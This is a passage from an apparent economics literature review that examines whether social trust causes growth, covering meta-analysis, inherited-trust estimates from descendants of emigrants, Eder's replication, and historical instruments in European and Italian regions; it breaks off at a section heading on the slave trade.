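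More trusting countries did not accumulate capital or education any faster, and if anything did so more slowly. This is evidence against the model of savers and brokers, in which trust raises growth by encouraging people to invest. Bjørnskov says the result contradicts both that model and one of Bjørnskov's own, in which trust makes firms more willing to hire educated workers. Trust could still raise growth by lowering transaction costs in general, lengthening planning horizons or helping people exchange ideas more freely.

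The effect on income growth as a whole is less certain. When Bjørnskov added controls for each country's dominant religion, the coefficient on trust fell by two-thirds and was no longer distinguishable from zero, although the effect on productivity remained. The income result raises a problem for Zak and Knack, who used the shares of three religious groups as instruments for trust. Those instruments are invalid if religion is related to growth other than through trust.

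Bjørnskov interprets the estimates as causal for two reasons. First, if slumps were lowering trust, leaving out periods of negative growth should change the results, but it changes them little. Second, if growth were raising trust, it should also distort the estimates for capital and education, but only productivity has a clear positive link with trust.

Neither argument deals with confounders. Honest courts, for example, might raise both trust and productivity without increasing schooling. One of Bjørnskov's own checks supports this possibility. When Bjørnskov added a measure of the rule of law, the coefficient on trust among democracies fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. In the full sample, which includes autocracies, the same measure made little difference.

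Bjørnskov and Méon (2015), in *The Productivity of Trust*, concluded that trust raises productivity through courts and other economic institutions. Hazledine (2022), in *Trust, Deep Trust, Productivity and Well-being in 136 Countries*, reports a similar pattern in a larger set of countries. Trust predicts output per worker when it is the only explanatory variable, but it adds no predictive power once the equation includes the standard determinants of productivity, such as education, physical capital and the quality of institutions. It does help predict those determinants, though.

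There are two ways to read this. Trust may lead people to build better schools and courts, which then make them richer. In that case, controlling for schools and courts removes the real effect of trust. Or good schools and courts may produce both trust and wealth, and the controls rightly remove a false effect. Hazledine prefers the first reading, which may be correct, but the regression gives the same numbers either way, so choosing between them requires another kind of evidence.

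Trust may also matter more where institutions are worse. Bjørnskov found that the link between trust and productivity weakened as regulation became more favorable to business, and disappeared once regulation was about as favorable as Germany's. Similarly, *Social Capital and Total Factor Productivity* (Baxamusa and Jha, 2026) found that American factories in counties with stronger norms of cooperation were more productive, particularly where corporate oversight was weak.

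European studies add some support. *Trust and productivity growth* reports a positive association between the two across 23 countries from 2000 to 2016. *Trust, Intangible Assets, and Productivity* covers 20 industries in 19 countries from 1995 to 2018 and reports larger gains from trust in industries that depend on intangible assets such as software and research. Comparing industries is more informative than most comparisons because good courts or a mild climate would help every industry in a country, while trust should help most where managers find work hard to monitor. But a good education system might also favor the industries that depend on intangible assets.

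### What 957 estimates add up to

The results conflict so much that a review's conclusion can depend on which studies it includes. In *Social Capital and Economic Growth*, Xue, Reed and van Aert (2024) tried to avoid this problem by collecting every suitable estimate they could find, 957 in total from 83 studies. Social capital is broader than trust and covers the norms and networks that help people cooperate, including club membership, volunteering and voting.

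The studies measure both social capital and growth in different units, so an average of their coefficients would mean nothing. Xue and colleagues converted each one into a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely social capital and growth move together after the study's other variables have done their work. The formula is

*r* = *t* / √(*t*² + *df*),

where *t* is the estimate divided by its standard error, and *df* is roughly the number of observations minus the number of coefficients. A *t* of 2, which is just about enough for statistical significance, gives a partial correlation of 0.37 in a study with 25 degrees of freedom, but only 0.10 in a study with 400.

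Researchers can also use that difference to detect publication bias. If researchers and journals prefer significant results, a small study will be published only when its estimate happens to be large, while a big study can be published with a modest one. Small studies will then report larger effects on average, and Xue and colleagues found this pattern. They fitted a line relating the size of each estimate to its standard error and extended it to a standard error of zero, as in an infinitely large study. In their preferred model, the average partial correlation fell from 0.175 to 0.028, which is not distinguishable from zero.

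The 0.028 is a partial correlation, not points of growth. Its square is the share of the remaining variation in growth that social capital accounts for, which is less than a tenth of one percent. A rough conversion based on the spread of growth and trust in Roth's 75 countries suggests that ten more points of trust would go with about 0.03 points of extra growth a year, roughly one-sixteenth of Deloitte's figure. The conversion ignores how the other variables change both spreads, so it gives only the order of magnitude.

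The correction may go too far, because small studies may report larger effects for reasons other than publication bias. Studies that compare whole countries at a single point in time are always small, since there are fewer than 200 countries. Larger studies more often follow places over time or compare regions. The line may therefore partly reflect a difference between research designs. When Xue and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics of each study, the corrected averages rose to between 0.042 and 0.060, and some were statistically significant. But even 0.10 is small among published estimates on growth, and the evidence of publication bias remained strong.

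The history of the research is also consistent with a biased record. The leading papers agree that trust helps growth, while the lower-profile papers that occasionally disagree tend to be later and use more data, as the economics blog Econlib (2017) noted in discussing Roth's 2009 study.

The correction for publication bias does not address reverse causality or confounders. About 70 percent of the estimates don't try to address either, so the 0.028 is mainly an average of correlations. Of the remaining estimates, about two-thirds use instruments and one-third use fixed effects. Xue and colleagues also predicted what a study would find if it followed countries over time, used both fixed effects and an instrument, and had no publication bias. The predictions were negative but close to zero, at −0.022 for a mixed group of countries and −0.043 for Europe and other rich countries.

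The estimates behind the average also vary widely. Xue and colleagues calculate that sampling error explains less than 3 percent of this variation. The rest reflects real differences in what the studies measured. Their predicted range for an individual study runs from a partial correlation of −0.44, a large harmful effect, to 0.40, a large beneficial one. The type of data, region, method and date each explained little of the difference. Xue and colleagues also left out studies that fitted a curve, so their meta-analysis cannot test Roth's arch, though an arch would produce this mixture of positive and negative results.

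Xue and colleagues also estimated each type of social capital separately, because including bowling clubs and voter turnout could have diluted the effect of trust. Only about 210 of the 957 estimates concern generalized trust. Before any correction, those had an average partial correlation of 0.22, higher than the average for the whole collection. After the correction, the effect of generalized trust was not significant either, and they could not distinguish it from the effects of the other types. Each group has so few independent studies that this does not rule out a moderate benefit from trust in particular, but the published record contains no reliable sign of a benefit as large and as general as half a point of growth for every ten points of trust.

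### Does growth create trust?

The oil study by Brückner, Chong and Gradstein remains the most direct cross-country test of whether growth raises trust. A rise in the oil price makes exporters richer and importers poorer, so their instrument multiplies the change in the logarithm of the world oil price by a country's average net oil exports as a share of its economy. If the price rises by half, its logarithm rises by about 0.41. The instrument is then 0.08 for a country whose net oil exports are 20 percent of its economy, and −0.016 for an importer with a share of −4 percent.

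People might become more trusting as their country gets richer for two reasons. They may start to trust strangers once they no longer depend on relatives for survival. They may also take a strong economy as a sign that their fellow citizens are behaving decently. Under the second explanation, growth could raise trust, which could then raise growth further.

This could substantially distort the early studies. A country that grew one percentage point a year faster from 1970 to 1992 would have ended up about 24 percent richer than it otherwise would have been. At the rate the oil study found, it would also have gained about 24 points of trust. In Zak and Knack's results, an extra point of annual growth goes with only 15 points of trust. The oil study's effect is implausibly large, but even a quarter of it would produce six points of trust, and researchers who ran a regression on trust surveys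 from the 1990s would mistakenly attribute some of the country's earlier growth to those six points.

Recessions can help test whether income affects trust. *The Effect of Income on Trust* (Ananyev and Guriev, 2014) studies Russia's 2009 crisis, when a worldwide slump cut incomes for reasons that had little to do with how much Russians trusted each other. Bjørnskov cites the later, published version as evidence that severe economic crises may lower trust, and acknowledges that long periods of poor growth could bias estimates like Bjørnskov's.

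Matching trust with later growth, as Roth did, only partly solves the problem, because slumps can outlast a five-year period. If a country's economy shrinks for eight years, people may become less trusting during the first five, and growth will still be poor in the next three. In the data, low trust then precedes low growth, even though the slump caused both. This makes the fall in trust in Greece, which had a long depression after 2009, hard to interpret.

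Trust may also be linked to growth through government regulation. A 2010 study by Philippe Aghion and colleagues found, according to Bjørnskov, that low-trust countries impose more regulations and more cumbersome ones. Aghion and colleagues explain this with a model in which distrust and regulation reinforce each other. People who expect businesses to cheat them demand more rules, even from a government they think is corrupt. Heavy regulation then discourages people from learning to cooperate without it, so the next generation is just as distrustful. Two countries that start out similar can therefore end up different, one with high trust and light regulation and the other with low trust and heavy regulation.

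In such a world, the country with light regulation may well grow faster, and a growth regression would show a benefit from trust. How much of that benefit a government could get by raising trust would depend on whether the rules also changed. Trust might fall again if the rules stayed in place, and voters might demand the rules back if the government relaxed them while people still expected to be cheated. Controlling for regulation does not separate its effect from that of trust, because regulation is both a result and a cause of distrust.

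Researchers need a difference in trust that recent growth and current rules cannot have caused. One candidate is the part of trust that people inherited from grandparents who grew up in another country.

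## Do the descendants of emigrants reveal the effect of trust on growth?

In *Inherited Trust and Growth* (2010), Algan and Cahuc proposed a way to trace changes in trust from long before the first comparable surveys. They used Americans' answers to the standard trust question to estimate how trusting people in their ancestors' countries had been generations earlier. The method depends on inherited trust, the part of a person's trust that comes from their forebears. If parents pass on some of their outlook, the trust of an American whose great-grandparents left Italy in 1900 may still partly reflect how much Italians trusted strangers at that time.

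Italy's prosperity in 2000 cannot have changed what emigrants taught their children decades earlier, so the method avoids the most obvious kind of reverse causality. Emigrants also left at different times, so researchers can estimate trust in each country at more than one date. They can then use country fixed effects to compare Italy with its own past across 65 years.

### Dating trust by ancestry and birth

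The data come from the General Social Survey, which asked Americans between 1977 and 2004 where their ancestors came from, whether their parents were born in the United States, and how many of their grandparents were. About a third of respondents named more than one country, and Algan and Cahuc used the one each respondent felt closest to. This gave 24 origins: 20 European countries, Canada, Mexico, India, and Africa as a single category.

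To explain a country's income in a given year, Algan and Cahuc wanted the trust of people who had left at least 25 years earlier. They also assumed that a generation lasts 25 years. For income in 1935, they therefore needed descendants of people who left before 1910, and they chose:

- second-generation Americans (at least one parent born abroad) born before 1910
- third-generation Americans (both parents born in the United States, but at least two grandparents born abroad) born before 1935
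- fourth-generation Americans (both parents and at least three grandparents born in the United States) born before 1960.

Americans born after those dates form the group for 2000. Their ancestors should have left between about 1910 and 1975.

Algan and Cahuc then compared each ancestry group with Swedish Americans of the same age, sex, education, income, employment status and religion. They measured a country's inherited trust as the difference in the share who say that most people can be trusted. Italian Americans were 2 percentage points less trusting than Swedish Americans in the 1935 group and 14 points less trusting in the 2000 group. British Americans went from 4 points more trusting than Swedish Americans to 5 points less trusting.

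Algan and Cahuc suggest that Sweden itself changed. In the 1880s it was so poor that more than 1 percent of its people emigrated each year, and in the early 1900s it lost more working days to labor disputes than any other country. Its leaders then reached a settlement and built a welfare state, while much of Europe went through world wars and dictatorship.

The last step relates inherited trust to income:

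income = *a*₀ + *a*₁ × inherited trust + *a*₂ × earlier income + *a*₃ × democracy + *F* + *e*.

Each country has one set of values for 1935 and one for 2000, all measured relative to Sweden. Income is in 1990 dollars per person. Earlier income is from 1870 for the first period and from the 1930s for the second. Democracy is a score for political institutions, *F* is the country's fixed effect, and *e* is everything else. Because *F* is the same in both periods, it disappears when one period is subtracted from the other:

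Δ*Y* = *a*₁Δ*T* + *a*₂Δ*X* + Δ*e*.

Here Δ means the change from 1935 to 2000, *Y* is income, *T* is inherited trust, and *X* is the controls (earlier income and democracy).

*a*₁ is the effect of trust only if descendants' answers reflect how trusting the old country was when their ancestors left, and do so in the same way in both groups. Also, nothing in Δ*e* can move together with Δ*T*, meaning that no unmeasured change altered both the trust emigrants carried and the later income of the country they left.

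### A gain of 546 percent

With both controls, *a*₁ is about 28,000. A country whose inherited trust rose by ten percentage points relative to Sweden's therefore gained about $2,800 per person relative to Sweden. The estimate is statistically significant, and remains so without Africa or without the other Nordic countries. Algan and Cahuc used the equation to calculate how much higher each country's income would have been in 2000 if its inherited trust had matched Sweden's. The table shows some of their results, with the number of Americans on whom each trust estimate is based.

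| Origin | Extra income in 2000 | Americans in 1935 group | Americans in 2000 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 546% | 1,720 | 673 |
| Russia | 69% | 51 | 272 |
| Mexico | 59% | 93 | 394 |
| Yugoslavia | 30% | 14 | 86 |
| Italy | 17% | 216 | 1,103 |
| France | 11% | 329 | 189 |
| Germany | 7% | 2,852 | 1,602 |
| United Kingdom | 6% | 3,282 | 1,071 |

The figure for Africa is so large mainly because the equation adds the same number of dollars for each point of trust, whether a country is rich or poor. Africa's inherited trust in 2000 was about 30 points below Sweden's, so closing the gap adds roughly $8,000 to income per person. That is about 40 percent of Britain's income per person at the time, and more than five times Africa's.

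Economists more often assume that a cause changes income by a percentage. Italy's 17 percent gain for a gap of 14 points is a little over 1 percent per point. At that rate, closing Africa's gap would raise its income by about 40 percent. Both versions fit Italy equally well, so the difference between 40 and 546 percent comes entirely from the assumed form of the equation.

Algan and Cahuc wrote a VoxEU column on an earlier version of the work, which covered 30 countries from 1949 to 2003. They put the gain at "more than 100%" for Africa and India and at 5 percent for France and Britain. The estimate for France and Britain is much closer to the later figures.

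The 546 percent is also part of a breakdown of the existing income gap between Africa and Sweden, not a forecast. Algan and Cahuc calculate in the same way that Africa's income would be 529 percent higher if it had started from Sweden's earlier income, and 265 percent higher with Sweden's fixed effect. Together, the three gains would make Africa about as rich as Sweden, so the calculation attributes about two-fifths of the gap to trust. It is not evidence of what would happen if trust in Africa rose by 30 points, and Algan and Cahuc themselves call Africa an extreme case.

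Even that share depends on treating African Americans' answers as evidence of trust in Africa. Most African Americans descend from people whom slave traders brought to America by force before 1808. Slavery, segregation and discrimination in the United States are at least as likely as attitudes inherited from Africa to explain why African Americans trust strangers less.

### Who the descendants are

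Many of the other estimates depend on very few people. The 1935 group includes 14 Americans of Yugoslav descent, 12 of Belgian, 11 of Portuguese and 7 of Indian. With 14 yes-or-no answers, the margin of error is about 26 percentage points in either direction, but Algan and Cahuc report a standard error of one point for the Yugoslav estimate, which would imply a margin of only two. India and Yugoslavia show the largest falls in inherited trust of all 24 origins.

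Small samples can make these estimates unreliable. For 1910, Algan and Cahuc estimated that trust inherited from Canada was 37 points higher than trust inherited from Sweden, but for 1935 they estimated that it was 2 points lower. Canadians can hardly have changed that much in 25 years, and only 34 Americans of Canadian descent met the birth-date rules for the 1910 estimate. Small groups alone don't explain why the estimated effect of trust is so large, since random errors in measuring trust usually shrink the estimate. But with only 24 origins, a few errors that happen to track income can create a strong correlation.

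The dating is also imprecise. The survey covers grandparents but no earlier ancestors, so the "fourth generation" includes people whose ancestors arrived in the 1600s. An American born in 1970 to an old colonial family counts as evidence of the trust of people who left Britain after 1910. Fourth-generation Americans make up 88 percent of the 1935 group and 46 percent of the 2000 group. The two groups therefore differ mainly in when the respondents themselves were born. If Italian Americans born after 1960 trust others less than those born earlier, the cause may lie in the United States rather than in Italy. Algan and Cahuc adjust for age, but that does not account for changes that affected one ancestry group in America more than another.

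Emigrants may also have been more or less trusting than the people who stayed. The fixed effects would remove a constant difference, but the difference may have changed over time. Algan and Cahuc acknowledge that people probably left Eastern Europe for different reasons before and after the Second World War. They reply that in the 2000 group, descendants' trust matches trust in the home country both among the second and third generations and among the fourth, whose ancestors left much earlier. This gives some reassurance about the 2000 group, but the growth estimate depends on the change between the two groups, and the same test shows no significant match for the 1935 group.

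Some descendants of immigrants also stop identifying with their ancestors' group, a pattern called "ethnic attrition" in research that Nowrasteh and Forrester cite. Successful grandchildren of Mexican immigrants, for example, might be more trusting than average and more likely to stop calling themselves Mexican. Trust among the remaining Mexican Americans would then fall from one generation to the next even if trust in Mexico had not changed.

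Finally, trust may fade too quickly to survive several generations. Giulietti, Rettore and Tonini (2016), in *The chips are down*, estimate that children inherit about a quarter of the variation in their trust from their parents. If families were the only channel, less than 2 percent of the variation would survive from immigrants to their great-grandchildren (¼ × ¼ × ¼). Yet Algan and Cahuc found that descendants' trust matched the home country's about as closely in the fourth generation as in the second and third. Churches and neighborhoods may also pass on trust. Or the match may reflect each group's position in American society more than inheritance.

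### Checking the estimates against other surveys

Algan and Cahuc tested their measure by comparing it with trust in the home countries, as measured by the World Values Survey around 2000. In the 2000 group, each extra point of trust in the home country was associated with 0.46 points more trust among the descendants of its emigrants in America. The link disappeared when they assigned each respondent a random home country, so ancestry seems to predict trust.

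For the 1935 group, the link with trust in 2000 was not statistically significant. Algan and Cahuc take this as a sign that trust in the home countries had changed since the ancestors left. But this is weak evidence of a change, because the estimate was 0.42, almost the same as for the 2000 group, and only its margin of error was wider.

Müller, Torgler and Uslaner (2012), in *A Comment on "Inherited Trust and Growth"*, argue that the 2000 wave has many anomalous results. According to Nowrasteh and Forrester, Müller and colleagues also found large differences between particular waves and national surveys taken at the same time, including in Britain and Canada, two of the 24 origins. When they used waves they consider more reliable, they found a much weaker link between the 1935 estimates and trust in the home countries. They also urge caution about the 1935 estimates in general, because most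 of the ancestry groups are tiny.

The weaker link could mean that trust in the home countries changed after the ancestors left, as Algan and Cahuc believe, or that the 1935 estimates are mostly noise. Nobody surveyed Italians about trust in 1935, so survey data can't show which explanation is right.

Müller and colleagues say they do not challenge the link between inherited trust and growth. Their new comparisons could not overturn it directly, because the growth equation uses only Americans' answers and national incomes. The World Values Survey serves only to check whether descendants' trust resembles trust in their ancestors' country. If that check is unreliable, the growth equation may still show a real correlation, but it is harder to say what is correlated with income.

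### What else changed between 1935 and 2000

Algan and Cahuc mention the world wars, totalitarian governments and communism as explanations for changes in trust, but all of these could also have made countries poorer for reasons unrelated to trust. Their control for political institutions covers only 1935–38 and the early 2000s. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic were democracies by 2000, so the control misses their four decades of communist rule.

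Algan and Cahuc ran several checks for such confounders. They controlled for primary schooling, religion and other inherited attitudes, including views on hard work, big business and married women with jobs. Trust remained significant, although only at the 10 percent level when they included all the attitudes at once. They also increased the minimum gap between the ancestors' departure and the measurement of income from 25 years to 50, and then to 75. They reasoned that an event that affected emigrants' trust 75 years earlier is less likely to affect income directly. In another check, they compared 2000 with 1910 instead of 1935. In all three cases, trust still had a significant effect after they controlled for earlier income. In the comparison with 1910, however, adding the control for political institutions halved the estimate and made it insignificant, which they do not discuss.

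Eder (2014), in *Three Essays on the Economic Effects of Violent Conflicts and Culture*, explains why these checks matter. In the main equation, trust dates from at least 25 years before income, but the control for earlier income dates from about 65 years before. An event between those two dates can therefore bias the estimated effect of trust. Suppose that trust has no effect on income, and that a war in 1950 makes a country both poorer and less trusting. Emigrants who leave in the 1950s pass on their distrust, and the country is still poorer in 2000. The control dates from the 1930s, before the war, so it cannot account for the damage, and the equation attributes the country's poverty to distrust. Fixed effects don't help, because the war was not a constant feature of the country. If trust instead dates from 50 or 75 years before income, it is about as old as the control, and most or all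 of the problem disappears.

Eder found two errors when repeating the longer-gap checks and the comparison with 1910. First, Algan and Cahuc's income figures for 1870 came from 1820 for some countries and from 1900–1909 for Russia and Yugoslavia. Second, they had left out the constant term, *a*₀, while including fixed effects for all but one of the places. In effect, they compared Africa with Sweden but every other country with its own average. Correcting both errors changed the main results little, but the checks then failed. The table shows the extra income per person that went with ten more points of inherited trust, before and after Eder's corrections.

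| Check | Algan and Cahuc | Eder's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of at least 50 years | $1,490 | −$76 |
| 1910 instead of 1935 | $1,729 | $16 |
| Gap of at least 75 years, 1950 instead of 1935 | $2,420 | $1,071 |

None of the corrected estimates is statistically significant. Eder also varied the main assumptions one at a time: the minimum gap, the length of a generation and the year of the first income figure. The effect was significant only for values close to those Algan and Cahuc had chosen. Eder then added newer rounds of the General Social Survey, up to 2012. The extra data should have made a real effect easier to detect, but the effect was never significant, even with Algan and Cahuc's original choices.

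*A replication of "Inherited Trust and Growth"* (Eder 2018) re-estimated the main equation with consistent dates for trust and earlier income. The effect of trust was neither statistically significant nor large enough to matter economically.

Trust may still have an effect. The corrected estimate for the 50-year gap has a margin of error of about $1,800, wide enough to include Algan and Cahuc's original $1,490. With 16 origins and two dates, the data cannot distinguish a substantial benefit from no effect, or from harm. But the longer gaps were Algan and Cahuc's main defense against the possibility that the same events damaged both trust and income. Without that defense, little supports a causal reading of the main result.

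### Causes that last for generations

Clemens and Pritchett (2016), in *The New Economic Case for Migration Restrictions*, raise an objection that would apply even with perfect data and very long gaps. Any feature of a country that affects both trust and development for more than four generations could produce the same correlation, even if trust had no effect on income. They give the example of slavery. Other researchers have found that the slave trade lowered both trust and income in Africa today, and slavery may plausibly have lowered trust among the descendants of enslaved people in America too. African Americans' answers about trust would then correlate with African incomes because slavery and the slave trade had lowered both. Clemens and Pritchett credit Raquel Fernández with a similar point.

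This objection still applies with fixed effects, which remove only constant differences in income. Algan and Cahuc measure income in dollars, and a constant cause can have a growing effect in dollars. Suppose that Sweden's income rises from $4,000 to $20,000 while poor geography keeps another country half as rich. The two grow equally fast, but the gap between them widens from $2,000 to $10,000. Subtracting the first gap from the second leaves $8,000, all of it due to geography. The control for earlier income would absorb this change if incomes had kept the same proportions since 1870 and the old figures were accurate. But the proportions changed, and Eder found that the figures came from the wrong years.

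The trust estimates may have a similar flaw. If the 1935 estimates are mostly noise, the "change" in a country's inherited trust is largely its level in 2000 plus random error. Regressing the change in income on the change in trust would then largely repeat the comparison between rich, trusting countries and poor, distrustful ones that Algan and Cahuc designed their method to avoid.

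## Can historical events isolate the effect of trust?

Researchers can also get around the lack of old surveys by using an old event as an instrument for trust, since today's incomes cannot have caused a medieval war or a nineteenth-century school system. The event must still satisfy the exclusion restriction, which means that it affects today's income only through trust.

Three influential studies trace present-day attitudes to past events in Europe, Italy and Africa. Only the European study estimates an effect on income, and it estimates the combined effect of several values, including trust.

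### Culture and income in European regions

In *Culture and Institutions*, Tabellini (2010) asks whether culture makes some European regions richer than others. The working-paper version, Tabellini (2005), covers 69 regions in France, West Germany, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Spain and Portugal. Tabellini compares regions within the same country because they have shared national laws for 150 years or more. Even under the same legal system, Italian judges take much longer over civil cases in the south than in the north.

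Tabellini measured culture with four answers from the World Values Survey in the 1990s:

- the share of people who say that most people can be trusted
- the share who think children should learn tolerance and respect for others
- how much control people feel they have over their own lives
- the share who think children should learn obedience, which Tabellini expected to hold a region back.

The main index of culture is roughly the sum of the first three minus the fourth. The outcome is income, measured by output per person in 1995–2000 as a percentage of the European Union average.

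The two instruments are the literacy rate around 1880 and a score for how far laws and assemblies constrained a region's rulers between 1600 and 1850. Tabellini reasoned that arbitrary rule taught people to distrust strangers and feel helpless, and that parents passed these attitudes on. He also controls for country, school enrollment in 1960 and the share of people living in cities around 1850, which stands in for past prosperity.

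Without instruments, one more point on the culture index goes with about 0.6 points more income. *Does Culture Cause Economic Development?* (Edwards, 2012), a reanalysis of the published study, reports that the figure rises to 1.11 with both instruments. Calabria, in southern Italy, had an income of 69 on this scale, and Lombardy, in the north, had 152. Their culture scores differ by about 49 points, so the larger estimate implies that having Lombardy's culture would raise Calabria's income to about 124, closing two-thirds of the gap.

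That figure is for the whole bundle. Tabellini also tried each value separately and found a large effect for trust, but Edwards points out that the instruments are too weakly related to the separate values to give reliable estimates. The separate estimate for trust could also include other effects of literacy. If literacy made people feel more in control of their lives and so work harder, it affected income in a way that had nothing to do with trust. Using the bundle avoids this problem but doesn't show how much of the 1.11 is due to trust. An AI intermediary that made strangers safer to deal with would presumably not change what parents teach their children about obedience, which is also in the bundle.

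### The cost of a direct effect

A little algebra shows what happens when the exclusion restriction fails. Let *Z* be the instrument, *T* trust and *Y* income. Leaving out constants and controls,

*T* = *pZ* + *u*

*Y* = *bT* + *dZ* + *e*.

Here *p* is the effect of the instrument on trust, and *b* is the effect of trust on income, which is what the researcher wants to know. The direct effect of the instrument on income is *d*, and the exclusion restriction says that *d* is zero. The terms *u* and *e* stand for everything else, which is assumed to be unrelated to *Z*. Putting the first equation into the second gives

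*Y* = (*bp* + *d*)*Z* + *bu* + *e*.

A researcher who compares places with different values of *Z* therefore sees income change by *bp* + *d* for each unit. The instrumental estimate divides this by the change in trust, *p*:

(*bp* + *d*)/*p* = *b* + *d*/*p*.

The estimate equals the true effect of trust on income plus a bias, which is the instrument's direct effect on income divided by its effect on trust. If the direct effect is 0.1 and the effect on trust is 0.2, the bias is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The researcher will then report an effect of 0.5 even if trust has no effect on income, and an effect of 1 if the true effect is 0.5.

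Because *p* is in the denominator, a small direct effect can cause a large bias when the instrument shifts trust only slightly. If the effect on trust were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the same direct effect would produce a bias of 1. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

### Did literacy raise income through skills?

Past literacy could raise income today even if it had never changed how much people trusted strangers. People who can read can keep accounts, follow technical instructions and learn new trades. A region with many such people in 1880 may have attracted industry, and its factories, engineers and suppliers may still be there.

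Tabellini controls for school enrollment in 1960, which removes some of this effect, but enrollment does not measure how much pupils learned or what their grandparents had built.

If both instruments were valid, each should give about the same estimate when used alone. Edwards found that literacy gives 1.74, while past political institutions give 0.75. Lombard culture would make Calabria slightly richer than Lombardy under the first estimate, but would close only about 45 percent of the gap between the two regions under the second.

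Even a small effect of literacy on income through skills could produce this difference. In the working paper, one more percentage point of literacy in 1880 is associated with 0.8 to 0.9 points more income today. Dividing that by 1.74 suggests that a point of literacy shifted the culture index by roughly half a point. If a point of literacy also raised today's income by half a point through skills, the formula gives a bias of about 0.5/0.5 = 1, enough to turn a true effect of 0.75 into 1.74.

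Edwards found that, with culture held constant, each additional point of literacy still predicts 0.68 more points of income. This suggests that literacy affects income directly, but does not prove it. The culture index is noisy because in some regions it comes from only 50 or 60 respondents, so the estimate for literacy may include some of the effect of culture that the index misses.

Leaving out literacy and using only past political institutions, a more plausible instrument, gives a very imprecise estimate. Edwards puts the 95 percent range at −0.14 to 3.86, after allowing for the fact that regions in the same country probably resemble each other. At the bottom of this range, culture would slightly reduce income, while at the top, Lombard culture would make Calabria more than two and a half times as rich as the average European region, which is implausible. Edwards concludes that the data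 show a clear association between culture and income but provide no evidence that culture affects income.

### Tabellini's defenses and a general objection

Tabellini called the method's assumptions strong and tested them in several ways. Illiterate regions might have stayed poor because they had specialized in farming, for example. When Tabellini controlled for the share of workers in agriculture in 1977, the estimated effect of culture shrank but remained significant. Urbanization in 1850 was unrelated to culture today, which suggests that the culture index does not simply reflect past wealth.

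Tabellini also tested whether the two instruments disagree by more than chance would explain, and found that they did not. But in Tabellini's simulations, the test detected a single bad instrument only 60 to 70 percent of the time, and it almost never detected a problem when both were bad. Both could well be bad here, since rulers who neglected schools may also have neglected roads.

Another possibility is that history made some regions rich and that wealth then changed their culture. To address this, Tabellini used an older sign of culture, Italy's 1946 referendum on the monarchy, and treated votes for the king as a sign of mistrust in democracy. Across 13 regions, those that historically had low literacy and unconstrained rulers cast more votes for the king, and they score lower on the culture index today. This shows that attitudes last, but southern Italy was already poorer than the north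 in 1946, so the votes could also reflect income.

The economist Steven Durlauf has raised an objection that applies to almost any instrument in a growth regression. Theories of growth are open-ended, meaning one can be true without making the others false. Trust may affect growth, and so may schools, ports, religion, inequality and colonial rule. A valid instrument for trust must be unrelated to every cause of growth that the equation leaves out, and economists have proposed many possible causes.

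The main strength of Tabellini's design is that it compares regions within a country, which leaves fewer other possible causes. Tabellini also replies that the best-known studies of how institutions affect growth rest on assumptions that are "not much better or worse" than his own. That may be true, but it could equally be a reason to doubt those studies.

Grossmann and Osikominu (2019), in *Let the Data Speak?*, propose that researchers derive instruments from an explicit economic model instead of intuition. They argue that their own model of education and income supports Tabellini's choices. A model can show that the exclusion restriction is consistent with a reasonable account of how an economy works, but that account may not be true of Calabria.

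They also explain why a surprising instrument deserves extra suspicion even when the results are statistically significant. Suppose that only one in ten proposed causal links is real, and that a study has a 50 percent chance of detecting a real one. Out of 1,000 studies, 100 test real links, and 50 of those find them. The other 900 produce 45 false positives at the usual 5 percent significance level. Only 50 of the 95 significant results, or about 53 percent, are therefore correct.

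Algan and Cahuc also object that instruments like these never change over time, so researchers cannot combine them with region fixed effects.

### Free cities and civic behavior in Italy

Much of the variation in Tabellini's data comes from Italy, and the political scientist Robert Putnam had already proposed an explanation for it. In the Middle Ages, many northern towns governed themselves while Norman kings ruled the south. Putnam suggested that self-government taught northerners to cooperate and that the habit survived.

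The north and south differ in so many other ways that simply comparing them cannot test this idea. *Long-Term Persistence* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2016) therefore compares towns within the north. A little over 1 percent of the 5,368 towns in its sample were free cities in the twelfth century.

They used three indicators of what they call civic capital, the shared beliefs and values that help people work together when each is tempted to leave the effort to others. Former free cities have about two more nonprofit organizations per thousand people, 30 percent above the northern average. These cities are also about 40 percentage points more likely to have an organ donation association, and their eighth-graders cheat less on a national mathematics test, by 13 percent of the average.

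How independent a town was also seems to matter. In 1158 the emperor Frederick I claimed direct control of Italy, and some free cities formed the Lombard League to fight him. Those cities now have 2.5 more nonprofits per thousand people than towns that were never free. The difference is 1.6 for free cities that stayed neutral and 1.1 for those that sided with the emperor.

Towns did not become free at random, so Guiso and colleagues used whether a town had a bishop before the year 1000 as an instrument. Free cities usually began with a sworn pact among leading citizens, and a bishop could enforce it by threatening to deny communion to anyone who broke it. With this instrument, the estimated effect on nonprofits doubles to 4.2 per thousand people. However, bishops might have encouraged charity directly or simply lived in important towns.

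The south is a good check because it had bishops but no free cities. If southern towns with bishops were also more civic, something other than self-government would have to explain it. Guiso and colleagues found no significant difference in nonprofits or cheating between southern towns with and without bishops. Northern towns that received a bishop only after 1400, too late to become free cities, did not have more civic capital either.

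The check was less successful for organ donation. Southern towns that had a bishop are 19 percentage points more likely to have an organ donation association. In the north the difference is 47 points, and the instrumental estimate is that self-government raises the probability by 122 points, which is impossible because a probability can't rise by more than 100 points. The margin of error extends down to about 89 points, but the formula for the bias suggests another explanation, that bishops had a direct effect. The northern figures imply that having a bishop raised a town's chance of becoming self-governing by about 39 points (0.47/1.22). If the direct effect of a bishop was 19 points in the north, as in the south, the bias is about 49 points (0.19/0.39). Removing it leaves an effect of 73 points, which is large but possible.

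On the whole, this is good evidence that a political experience can affect civic behavior for centuries, but it is less clear that the experience affected trust. None of the three indicators is the standard survey question about trust, and Guiso and colleagues propose that the effect runs through people's confidence in their own ability to get things done. Consistent with this, pupils in former free cities are more likely to attribute success to effort and failure to bad luck or other outside causes.

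The study also does not estimate whether civic capital makes towns richer. It includes income only as a control, which reduces the estimated effect from about 1.8 to 1.5 nonprofits per thousand people.

### The slave trade and mistrust in Africa

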